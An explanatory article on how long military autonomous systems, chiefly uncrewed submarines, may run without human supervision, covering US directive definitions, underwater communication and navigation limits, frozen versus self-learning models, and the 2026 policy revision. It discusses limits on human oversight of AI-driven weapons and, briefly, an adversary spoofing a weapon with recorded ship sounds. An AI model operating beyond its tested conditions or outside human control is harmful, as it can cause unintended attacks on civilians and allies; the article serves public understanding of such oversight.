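# How long military autonomous systems may operate unsupervised, and why they are kept from learning in the field

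## What does it mean for a military system to operate unsupervised?

A military system operates unsupervised when no human can observe it and intervene in what it is doing. Such systems include crewless submarines, boats, ground vehicles and aircraft, some armed and many not, and they may run unsupervised for anything from a few seconds to several months. Some lose contact because an enemy jams their radio links, others because they work where radio hardly reaches, such as under water. Armed forces want them for such places. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, says lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems may not work. It also says that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a common belief. People therefore have to decide how long a machine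 may run unsupervised and what they need to know about it first.

### Three lengths of time

Discussions of long missions easily confuse three durations. A machine's endurance is how long its fuel, power and parts can keep it running. Its unsupervised period is the time during which no human can observe it and intervene. Its authority to use force, if it carries weapons, lasts as long as a commander allows. A time limit is a cap that a rule or a commander puts on the unsupervised period or on the authority to use force. Endurance is limited physically, by things like battery charge and bearing wear.

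In a hypothetical patrol, a navy sends out an armed, uncrewed submarine with enough stored energy for 60 days. Every 5 days it rises to exchange messages with its operators ashore. During the contact on day 20, the commander authorises it to attack one type of warship inside a marked area for 6 hours, starting the next morning. The submarine's endurance is 60 days and its unsupervised period is 5 days, but it is authorised to use force for only 6 of the patrol's 1,440 hours, or about 0.4 per cent.

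Each figure can change independently. A bigger battery might extend the endurance to 120 days, but the operators would still hear from the submarine every 5 days. If fishing boats overhead make it unsafe to surface on day 25, the unsupervised period doubles to 10 days, even though the battery and the orders haven't changed.

The 6 hours in which the submarine may attack fall entirely between two contacts, so the commander cannot call off the attack if a ceasefire begins overnight. If the submarine had a working data link during those hours, an operator could watch it throughout. Limiting how long the submarine may use force is therefore not a substitute for supervising it. The limit also doesn't address the other 1,434 hours, when the submarine may not attack anything but can still collide with a ferry or stray into another state's waters.

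Supervision also requires both monitoring a system and being able to intervene. Operators who receive a vehicle's position every minute but cannot send it an order are not supervising it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, likewise defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It requires controllable AI throughout the national security agencies. By that definition, the operators of the invented submarine control it briefly every fifth day. The public text does not explain how the requirement applies to the days between, but the order also provides for a classified annex, which might.

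### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines autonomy by whether the system or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla, rather than a whole class of ship or model of tank.

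The invented submarine's orders named a type of warship, so it was working as an autonomous weapon that morning. If the commander had picked out one particular flotilla on day 20, the same submarine with the same software could have been working as a semi-autonomous weapon, though nobody would have been watching in either case. The directive's semi-autonomous category even includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch, where the crew relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. The label depends on who chose the target, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone can still stop the attack.

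The label can also stop applying as time passes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security analysis of the directive, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, but the analysis concludes that doing so would arguably break the link to the human choice. A longer delay gives targets more time to move, so a flotilla that a commander picked out on day 20 could be anywhere by day 24.

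Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Just Security roughly matches the first phrase to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. US rules do not require a human in the loop, although people often think they do. The phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank published while the previous edition of the directive was in force. The current edition requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

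A weapon's hardware also does not show whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security regards it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission cycle by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice they work as semi-autonomous weapons. This matters for long missions because an operator who loses the link to a drone can no longer approve its attacks. Either the drone then cannot attack, or it has to be restrained in some other way.

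Unarmed machines can also run unsupervised. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms (or to mines), so a submersible that maps the seabed for a month with nobody in contact is not an autonomous weapon. It does fit the Pentagon's broader term, "autonomous system". *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines this as a system with the authority to make decisions without human intervention, and does not require it to carry weapons.

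These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House gave the head of the department, now called the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive. No new text seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

### Verification, validation and testing

Before departure, somebody has to judge whether the machine can operate without people for the planned time. This involves verification, which is checking that the system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that the specification suits the real use. Suppose the submarine's specification requires its sonar to detect an object 2 metres across at a distance of 200 metres. Engineers verify the sonar by measuring whether it does. They validate the requirement by asking whether 200 metres leaves enough room to turn at patrol speed, and whether detecting 2-metre objects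 is the right requirement in waters full of drifting nets, which could catch the submarine even if its sonar meets the specification.

Much of the evidence about a system's performance comes from test and evaluation, in which testers run the system under chosen conditions and assess the results. The Department of Defense directive requires developmental testing, which accompanies the design work, and operational testing, which imitates real use. For a weapon, real use includes an adversary who adapts. One purpose of these requirements is to give commanders confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area they intended.

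A system's tested conditions are the environments, tasks and adversary actions for which test evidence exists. The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A hundred faultless dives in a calm summer fjord are good evidence that a submarine is reliable there, but weak evidence of how it will perform under winter ice. During an unsupervised period, no operator can notice the ice and call the submarine back.

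### Frozen models and learning in the field

Test results are only useful if the system at sea is the same one that engineers tested. With conventional software, ensuring this mostly means keeping track of versions. But newer systems often contain an AI model, which uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs. Its decision logic comes from patterns in the training data, as the Department of Defense manual explains, rather than from code that programmers write by hand.

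Suppose the submarine has to tell ships from background noise, and its model uses only the loudness of a sound in one frequency band. The model outputs "ship" if the loudness is above a threshold and "background" if it is below. Engineers collect recordings, label each one, and run an algorithm that searches for the threshold with the fewest mistakes. That search is called training, and the threshold is the model's only parameter. If the background recordings cluster around 40 decibels and the ship recordings around 60, the algorithm might settle on 50. Real models can have millions of parameters, and training sets them in the same general way.

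If the engineers lock the threshold at 50 for the whole deployment, they have a frozen model. They could instead let the software keep running averages of the sounds it has labelled as background and as ships, and set the threshold halfway between the two. The submarine leaves port with averages of 40 and 60. In a noisy strait, the background average rises to 48, and the threshold moves to (48 + 60) / 2 = 54. This is in-field learning, in which a deployed system changes its own model using data it collects during the deployment. The software now labels a quiet ship at 52 decibels as background, though it would have reported the same ship with the threshold it had in port. The higher threshold has a benefit, because a threshold of 50 might have produced a false alarm at every loud wave, but the engineers tested the software at 50 and have no results for 54.

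A frozen model still reacts to new inputs. The locked threshold labels a 45-decibel sound "background" and a 55-decibel sound "ship", even if nobody has heard that sound before, and a frozen steering program can turn away from a boat that wasn't in any test plan. Frozen software can also store information, such as a map or the remaining charge, but the rule that turns inputs and stored records into an action stays the same. If testers replay the same recordings from the same starting point on day 1 and on day 60, the frozen model gives the same answers, apart from any randomness its designers built in, while the learning version may give different ones.

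The line is thin in an example this small, because the moving threshold could also be described as a fixed formula with background noise as an extra input. Testers could try every whole-number threshold from 40 to 60, but they could not try every setting of a model with a million parameters. The Pentagon's term "operating state" is broad enough to cover both cases. The directive defines it as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system, and an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of what can change it.

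The Department of Defense manual mostly treats learning as finished before the decisive tests. Developers train the model on one dataset and tune the settings of the training process on another, called the validation dataset (a narrower sense of "validation" than the one above). Test datasets are used "when intended learning is complete", and testers keep back a further set that the developers never see. But the manual does not rule out learning in the field, since it also directs testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system learns from the data around it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, is outside the manual's scope until test procedures mature. The manual also warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Test results for one set of parameters therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another model trained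 the same way.

After engineers freeze a model, the data it receives at sea may differ more and more from the data they trained and tested it on, as ships get new engines and the seasons change. This is called drift. Engineers can respond by retraining the model ashore, testing the new version and loading it at the next port call, but first somebody has to notice the drift. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, of ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small (ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage), and the survey did not single out machines that work out of contact, where monitoring is hardest.

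The commander of the hypothetical patrol still has two questions. Given what testers have seen the submarine do, how long may it stay out of contact, and for how much of that time may it use force? And when it surfaces on day 60, is it still the same system they tested?

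## Why are submersibles the hardest systems to supervise?

The hypothetical submarine goes five days between messages because sea water blocks almost every way of reaching it. Radio fades within centimetres or metres, and light within tens of metres. Sound travels much further, but it is slow and carries little data. The submarine can come up to use radio, but that makes it easier to find. The figures below come mostly from research vehicles and do not cover named naval programmes.

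### Why radio does not reach a submerged vehicle

Salt makes sea water conduct electricity, and a radio wave loses energy by driving currents through any conductor it enters. Engineers express this loss as a skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to about 37 per cent. *Attenuation and Skin Depth*, a geophysics reference page, approximates the skin depth in metres as 503 divided by the square root of the product of frequency (in hertz) and conductivity (in siemens per metre). *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) puts the conductivity of sea water at about 4 siemens per metre.

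At 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, the skin depth is 503 / √(100,000,000 × 4), or about 2.5 centimetres. Twenty-five centimetres of water is ten skin depths, which cuts the signal's amplitude by a factor of about 22,000. Lower frequencies reach deeper, with skin depths of 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz and 80 metres at 10 hertz.

Navies use low frequencies to send orders to submerged submarines. But the transmitters need antennas too large for any submarine to carry, so the link runs only from shore to boat. Omeke and colleagues note that at the lowest frequencies it delivers only bits per minute. Supervisors ashore could send a short recall signal to a submarine listening at the right depth, but they would not know whether the signal had arrived.

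Light can carry far more data, over a gigabit per second across 100 metres in the best conditions. But it reaches only 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water, and a few metres or less in murky coastal water. The transmitter and receiver also have to point at each other.

### Sound is slow and carries little data

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message over 30 kilometres takes 20 seconds, and the reply takes another 20. Radio would cover the same distance in a ten-thousandth of a second. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) lists retransmission, keeping clocks in step, and any control that relies on feedback among the things the delay complicates.

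Submersibles are slow enough that the delay alone doesn't always rule out remote control. A submersible moving at 1.6 metres a second takes 125 seconds to reach an object that its sonar detects 200 metres ahead. If the operator is 30 kilometres away, the messages take 40 of those seconds, leaving 85 for a decision. At 100 kilometres the messages take 133 seconds, so the order to turn arrives after the collision.

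The data rate is a tighter limit. Sea water absorbs high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound, so a long link has to use low frequencies, which leave less bandwidth. Usable bandwidth therefore depends on distance, unlike in ordinary radio (Lucani, Stojanovic and Médard, 2008, *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity*). *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of test signals from eight sets of experiments at sea. Their rates are given in symbols, the elements of a signal, which typically carry a bit or two each. The signal carried about 5,000 symbols a second over 3 to 7 kilometres off Rhode Island, 4,000 over 14 kilometres off Japan, and only 37.5 over 3,250 kilometres between California and Hawaii in 1994.

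If each symbol carried one bit and none were lost, a one-megabyte sonar image would take about 27 minutes to send at the Rhode Island rate, during which the submarine would travel more than 2.5 kilometres. At the California–Hawaii rate it would take 59 hours. Both rates were used to probe the water rather than deliver messages, so a working modem could do better or worse. A 200-bit status report would take only 0.04 seconds to send at the Rhode Island rate. An operator within a few kilometres could therefore quickly learn that the software had labelled a contact "warship", but would wait a long time for the evidence behind the label. An operator who approved an attack before that evidence arrived would mostly be trusting the software.

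Echoes make the link less reliable. In shallow water, sound bounces off the surface and the seabed, and Omeke and colleagues report that the echoes can arrive more than 100 milliseconds apart. At 5,000 symbols a second, each symbol then overlaps with about 500 others, and the receiver has to separate them while the pattern of echoes changes. Transmitting also takes power, typically 10 to 100 watts. A compact sensor with a 100 watt-hour battery could transmit for at most ten hours, so more frequent contact can reduce endurance.

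*Morpheus* (2022), a paper on a small research submersible, concludes that underwater vehicles "cannot be remotely controlled", unlike vehicles on land, on the water's surface or in the air. This is about right for a vehicle on a long patrol, but too strong for one that is connected by cable or close enough to receive short commands by sound.

### Contact can give the vehicle away

Surfacing more often to communicate would expose a submersible to cameras, radar and other surveillance, as Albore, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) explain in *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation*. If it stays down and sends messages by sound, others can hear them. According to *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025), operators mostly send underwater vehicles out alone to keep them hidden, even where several could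 do the job better together. Monitoring is the part of supervision that most compromises concealment, because the vehicle has to send reports, whereas it can listen for orders silently.

Suppose an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the submarine each time it surfaces to make contact. On the 60-day patrol, contact every 5 days means 11 surfacings before the last day and a 10 per cent chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.99^11). Daily contact means 59 surfacings and a 45 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is invented, and the risks would not really be independent, since an enemy who saw the submarine once would search nearby. Still, a commander who shortened the unsupervised period from five days to one would have to accept a much higher chance of losing the submarine.

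How long a submersible goes unsupervised is partly a tactical choice. A vehicle mapping the seabed in friendly waters could surface every few hours and lose only time and energy. An armed submarine near an enemy coast has the strongest reason to stay silent, and its mistakes could also be the worst.

### Position error grows between fixes

Water blocks the radio signals used for satellite navigation, so a submerged vehicle has to estimate its position from its last known position, heading and speed, a method known as dead reckoning. An inertial navigation system does this with gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. *Velocity-Aided Navigation in GNSS-Denied Environments* explains that the software has to add up the accelerometer readings twice, first to get speed and then distance, so a small error grows quickly. A constant accelerometer error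 of 50 millionths of gravity produces a position error of about 0.9 metres after one minute and 88 metres after ten.

Most long-range vehicles therefore also measure their speed directly. A Doppler velocity log bounces sound off the seabed and works out the speed from the change in pitch. *BIND-USBL* (2026) uses a simple model in which a constant velocity error makes the position error grow only in proportion to time, plus some random error. An error of 5 centimetres a second would put the vehicle 180 metres off after an hour and 4.3 kilometres off after a day.

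With good instruments, the error in a submersible's estimated position can be small. *A Novel INS and Doppler Sensors Calibration Method* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports three runs in the South China Sea at depths of 60 to 180 metres, in which the team compared the vehicle's estimated position with a satellite fix each time it surfaced. After legs of about 30 kilometres, the estimate was off by 53 to 90 metres, or at most 0.3 per cent of the distance. After the longest leg, 60 kilometres, it was off by only 27 metres, so errors sometimes cancel out and the percentage is a rule of thumb. The vehicle carried high-grade gyroscopes, and the team had calibrated its sensors beforehand in a river.

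Other vehicles do much worse. *A Deep Learning Approach To Dead-Reckoning Navigation For Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021) gives an error of 3 to 4 per cent for Tethys, a long-range research vehicle with a Doppler log. In the field trials of *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026), the error averaged 5 to 10 per cent of the distance, or about 100 metres an hour. Those runs lasted about 15 minutes each, and the researchers counted the largest error during a run rather than the error at the end, so the comparison with Tang's figures is a little unfair.

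The difference matters if a commander has limited an attack to a marked area. Suppose the submarine takes a satellite fix at noon on day 20, and its authority to use force ends at noon the next day. At 1.6 metres a second it will have travelled about 138 kilometres. An error of 0.3 per cent of that distance would put it 0.4 kilometres off, and an error of 4 per cent would put it 5.5 kilometres off. If the marked area is a square with 20-kilometre sides, the submarine has to stay inside every edge by at least the size of its error to be reasonably sure of remaining within the area. It could still use 92 per cent of the area with the smaller error, but only 20 per cent with the larger one. Without the margin, it might attack outside the area while recording its position as inside.

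All this assumes that the Doppler log can reach the seabed. Over deep water it may be able to measure only speed relative to the surrounding water, so it misses any current carrying the vehicle along. An undetected current of 0.1 metres a second moves the submarine 8.6 kilometres a day, or 43 over five days. *Long-Term Inertial Navigation Aided by Dynamics of Flow Field Features* (Song and Mohseni, 2017) tests a way to correct for this by comparing the currents around a small vehicle with a map of currents loaded beforehand. In one modelled flow, the error stayed under 3 per cent of distance for six hours. In a further evaluation over 24 hours, Song and Mohseni could claim only that it stayed under 25 per cent.

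A vehicle can also get position fixes without surfacing. Albore and colleagues propose dropping acoustic beacons along the route, each with a range of up to 2 kilometres. They have shown the idea only in planning software with a simplified ocean, and an enemy might hear the beacons. Another method is to match depth soundings to a map of the seabed. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (Valdenegro-Toro, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of this method on data from three missions in the Southern Ocean, the longest lasting 77 hours and covering 195 kilometres. The position error stayed bounded throughout. The method needs a map and an uneven seabed, and in a simulated crossing of the Arctic Ocean it worked less well over a flat basin.

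However, better navigation removes one reason to surface, so a vehicle that can find its own way for thousands of kilometres may well spend longer out of contact with its supervisors.

### Aircraft and surface vessels usually have a link

Aircraft and boats can normally use radio, and even a relay through a high satellite adds only about a quarter of a second each way. An enemy can jam the radio link with noise and block or fake satellite navigation signals. Navigation then gets worse, much as it does under water. In *Performance Evaluation of IMU and DVL Integration in Marine Navigation*, the estimated position of a surface vessel using a cheap inertial sensor and its ordinary speed log was off by up to 943 metres after an hour without satellite fixes.

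But jamming usually affects a limited area, and the jammer has to keep transmitting, which reveals where it is. Designers of a submersible have to treat a lost link as normal, while designers of an aircraft can treat it as an emergency and program the aircraft to turn back towards friendly territory, where the link may return.

Submersibles go without contact for far longer than aircraft. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues describe vehicles that can operate for several months, which also gives parts more time to fail. Aircraft are harder to supervise in one respect, because more can go wrong in each minute without contact. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in a minute, while a submersible covers less than 100 metres.

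### Decisions have to be made before departure

If operators can reach the submarine only every few days, they have to decide in advance what they would otherwise decide during the mission. For example, they must decide what it should do if it misses a scheduled contact, how uncertain its position may be before it gives up the attack, and whether it should surface if it has a leak but an enemy ship is nearby.

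Before launching the Morpheus vehicle, according to *Morpheus*, the operator sets limits such as the maximum depth, the minimum battery voltage and the maximum pressure inside the hull, where a rise would indicate a leak. If the vehicle breaks a limit, its software switches to a safe mode chosen for that limit. The operator also sets how long the steering software may control the vehicle. When that time runs out, the vehicle carries out its procedure for ending the mission.

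Operators can also plan some supervision into the mission. In one project that Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues summarise, several mine-hunting vehicles met at scheduled points, where they could share data and divide up the remaining work, and an operator could check on them. In simulations, vehicles that met this way handled new work better than vehicles with fixed tasks. But the vehicles must be able to reach the meeting point, and an operator or a relay must be there.

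Rules written ashore also work only if the vehicle recognises the situations they were written for. A submarine ordered to hold fire when fishing boats are within 2 kilometres can easily check the distance with a reliable range reading, but this does not help if its sonar software has labelled the boats as background noise. An operator with a live link and enough data might notice the mistake. Without contact, the submarine would apply the rule correctly to the mislabelled data and attack.

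## What do United States rules say about time?

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to keep its attacks within the time its commanders intended. Commanders choose the length of that time, and the rule sets no limit in hours or days on unsupervised operation. The commander of the invented submarine could authorise attacks for 6 hours, 6 days or longer, if the test evidence, the weapon's official approval and the law of war allowed it. As far as the public record shows, the rule's January 2023 edition still applied in early December 2026.

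### The time rule

The Department of Defense directive requires testing, training and tactics to establish, among other things, "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

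Suppose the submarine's authority to attack runs from 06:00 to noon, and its torpedoes travel at 20 metres a second. A torpedo takes 10 minutes to reach a ship 12 kilometres away, so the submarine has to fire by 11:50, because the rule requires it to complete the engagement by noon. If the ship turns away and the torpedo is still chasing it at noon, the torpedo has to shut down. The submarine could request more time, but contacting its operators during an attack might reveal its position, so a submerged weapon will usually have to stop.

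The directive's glossary does not define "engagement", so it is unclear how the rule applies to long missions. If an engagement begins only when the weapon has picked out a target, a submarine could search for 30 days and still comply, provided it finished each attack promptly. If the search is part of the engagement, all 30 days have to fit the commander's intentions. This wider reading suits the purpose of the rule better, since a commander presumably has a view on when the search should end. Even under this reading, the rule would allow a 30-day search if the commander intended one.

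On either reading, the rule limits only attacks, so the submarine may stay at sea for its full 60 days, and out of contact for 5 or 10 days at a time, without breaking it. The directive also tells designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications. But it explains this duty in terms of unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A submarine that accidentally rams a ferry has not used force in that sense. Collisions fit more naturally under Military Standard 882E, which the directive calls for in system-safety engineering.

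### What limits the commander's choice

The directive requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field, to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. If testers have studied the submarine's target search for no more than 12 hours at a time, an order to search for 6 days would be hard to reconcile with that duty. Rules of engagement for a particular operation could set a shorter limit.

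But the directive gives no method for calculating how long a weapon may operate unsupervised from how long it was tested. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Commanders must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The directive rejects the idea that they must seek the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never engaging anything.

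A single published time limit would not suit every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles can finish an engagement in seconds, while a submarine may need many hours to find a single target. A one-hour cap would be far too long for the gun but could stop the submarine before it found its target. The drawback of setting limits case by case is that the people who choose them often want the mission to go ahead, and outsiders have no published figure to hold them to.

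### Two senior reviews

Part of the check on commanders comes earlier, from senior officials in Washington, who must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. For fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, so sending a prototype submarine on a real patrol would count.

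At the first review, the officials verify that the design lets the weapon complete its engagements within the intended time and area, and that it accounts for risks to things that are not targets. They also check that there are plans for testing and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second review, they look at how the weapon performed in realistic tests, whether operators are adequately trained, and whether anyone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the use of the weapon. Lawyers must also have completed a full review.

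The checklist for the second review does not mention the timeframe, though the officials may well consider it because the general testing requirement still includes it. The directive makes the timeframe a separate item only while the submarine is a design, before there is much evidence of how long anyone can trust it alone. Later lengthening the submarine's authority from 6 hours to 6 days would not automatically trigger a new review, unless the change made the mission or another listed feature substantially different from what the officials had approved.

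Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior reviews and go through ordinary procurement approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by striking objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects;
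- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming a radar.

The two defensive exemptions depend on a working communications link, because an operator has to be able to stop the weapon. An operator ashore cannot do that while an uncrewed submarine is out of contact.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. According to Breaking Defense's report on the 2023 edition, the Deputy Secretary can waive either review or both. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. Even with a waiver, the military must still test the weapon, review its legality and keep its engagements within the intended time.

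### How the rules apply to different submersibles

Whether and how strictly these rules apply to a submersible depends on its weapons and on who selects its targets, not on how long its mission lasts.

| Submersible, out of contact | Does the time rule apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | No | No |
| Armed, attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No, if it has no intended autonomous mode |
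| Armed, selects and attacks targets itself | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Selects equipment to jam, but uses no lethal or kinetic force | Yes | No |
| Intercepts incoming torpedoes by itself | Yes | Yes, because no operator can supervise it |

The directive does not cover an unarmed submersible, although the Pentagon's test manual and the White House memorandum still apply to it. If engineers later add a torpedo tube, the directive applies too, even if the submersible's software and patrol length stay the same.

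An armed submersible whose operator selects every target must obey the time rule but can be exempt from the senior reviews. This exemption covers only weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation, so a navy could not claim it for a submarine with an autonomous mode by promising to leave that mode off. Pentagon policy calls for officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders need specific approval to switch a weapon to a use outside the exemptions.

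The directive sets no time limit on an operator's selection of a target. If the submarine takes four days to catch up with the chosen flotilla, the commander's timeframe is the main protection against attacking a group that has changed since the operator selected it.

The submarine that chooses which warships to attack needs both reviews and a timeframe. A submarine that fires small interceptors at incoming torpedoes while out of contact would need them too, although the same interceptor on a crewed ship could be exempt if the crew could stop it. The exemptions make sense for weapons that must react in seconds with people nearby, but they are of little use for armed vehicles on long patrols out of contact.

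The directive also excludes mines, which can wait for a target far longer than most uncrewed vehicles can stay at sea. It does not define a mine, so an official would have to decide whether the time rule applies to a device with features of both a mine and an autonomous weapon, such as one that sits on the seabed and releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

### The revision ordered in 2026

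The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language report based on the Washington Post, said that no new edition had appeared by the end of September.

The memorandum does not mention time limits, but its general policies could make them longer or shorter. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might mean lighter reviews and longer missions. It also requires testing, reliability and controllability. If the Pentagon read controllability strictly, it could require more frequent contact with submersibles than their operators want.

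Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the order in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis, and asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new edition sped up fielding or compressed testing. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace. An adversary who understood this would have a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon fielded in haste.

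Gallego's argument about autonomous weapons in general applies even more strongly to a weapon out of contact. If an enemy played the recorded sounds of a warship near an allied ferry, an operator watching live data might become suspicious and call off the attack. On the invented patrol, the operators might not learn of the attack until days later. They also could not warn the submarine that an allied ship had entered the marked area. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June to questions including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported about a week after the letter that he had not heard back.

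Some evidence supports his worry about testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the proposed funding of its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons have met them. According to the audit that KJZZ covered, the division that teaches Pentagon staff about responsible AI had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. These figures suggest that fewer people would be available to do the work as the number of autonomous weapons grows, though they do not prove that anyone has cut a test short.

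Supporters of faster fielding point to what rivals are doing. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy could be out of date within six months and that the United States had to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. Hegseth has argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same article said drones caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

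In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting manual without announcing it. The manual says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The manual also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

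The argument from speed contains two arguments, and the second applies better to submersibles. The first is that people cannot react quickly enough in a fight. This is persuasive for a gun facing a swarm of missiles, but less so for a submarine on a 60-day patrol, which is alone mainly because radio cannot reach it. For most of its patrol, such a submarine also lacks the kind of human monitoring the manual describes. The second argument is that slow procurement leaves forces with old equipment. This applies under water too, since forces cannot use a new submarine during a two-year delay.

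Officials in charge of the new programmes say they want evidence from use as well. In an October letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". This could work well for small drones because their users could gather results quickly. In the two months (1,440 hours) of one submarine patrol, a drone could make 4,320 consecutive flights of 20 minutes each.

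Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 edition, told NOTUS that he was less worried than Gallego about a revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human judgement into law. Some critics had considered the 2023 edition itself too permissive. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into service.

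A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may settle some of this by law. In June the Armed Services Committees of the Senate and the House each approved a version of the annual defence bill. The Senate text would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new edition of the directive. According to Liang, the Senate text would also require weapons to allow for human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, provide monitoring data to their controllers and keep records of how they select targets. A new repository would record failures, unintended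 behaviour and near misses.

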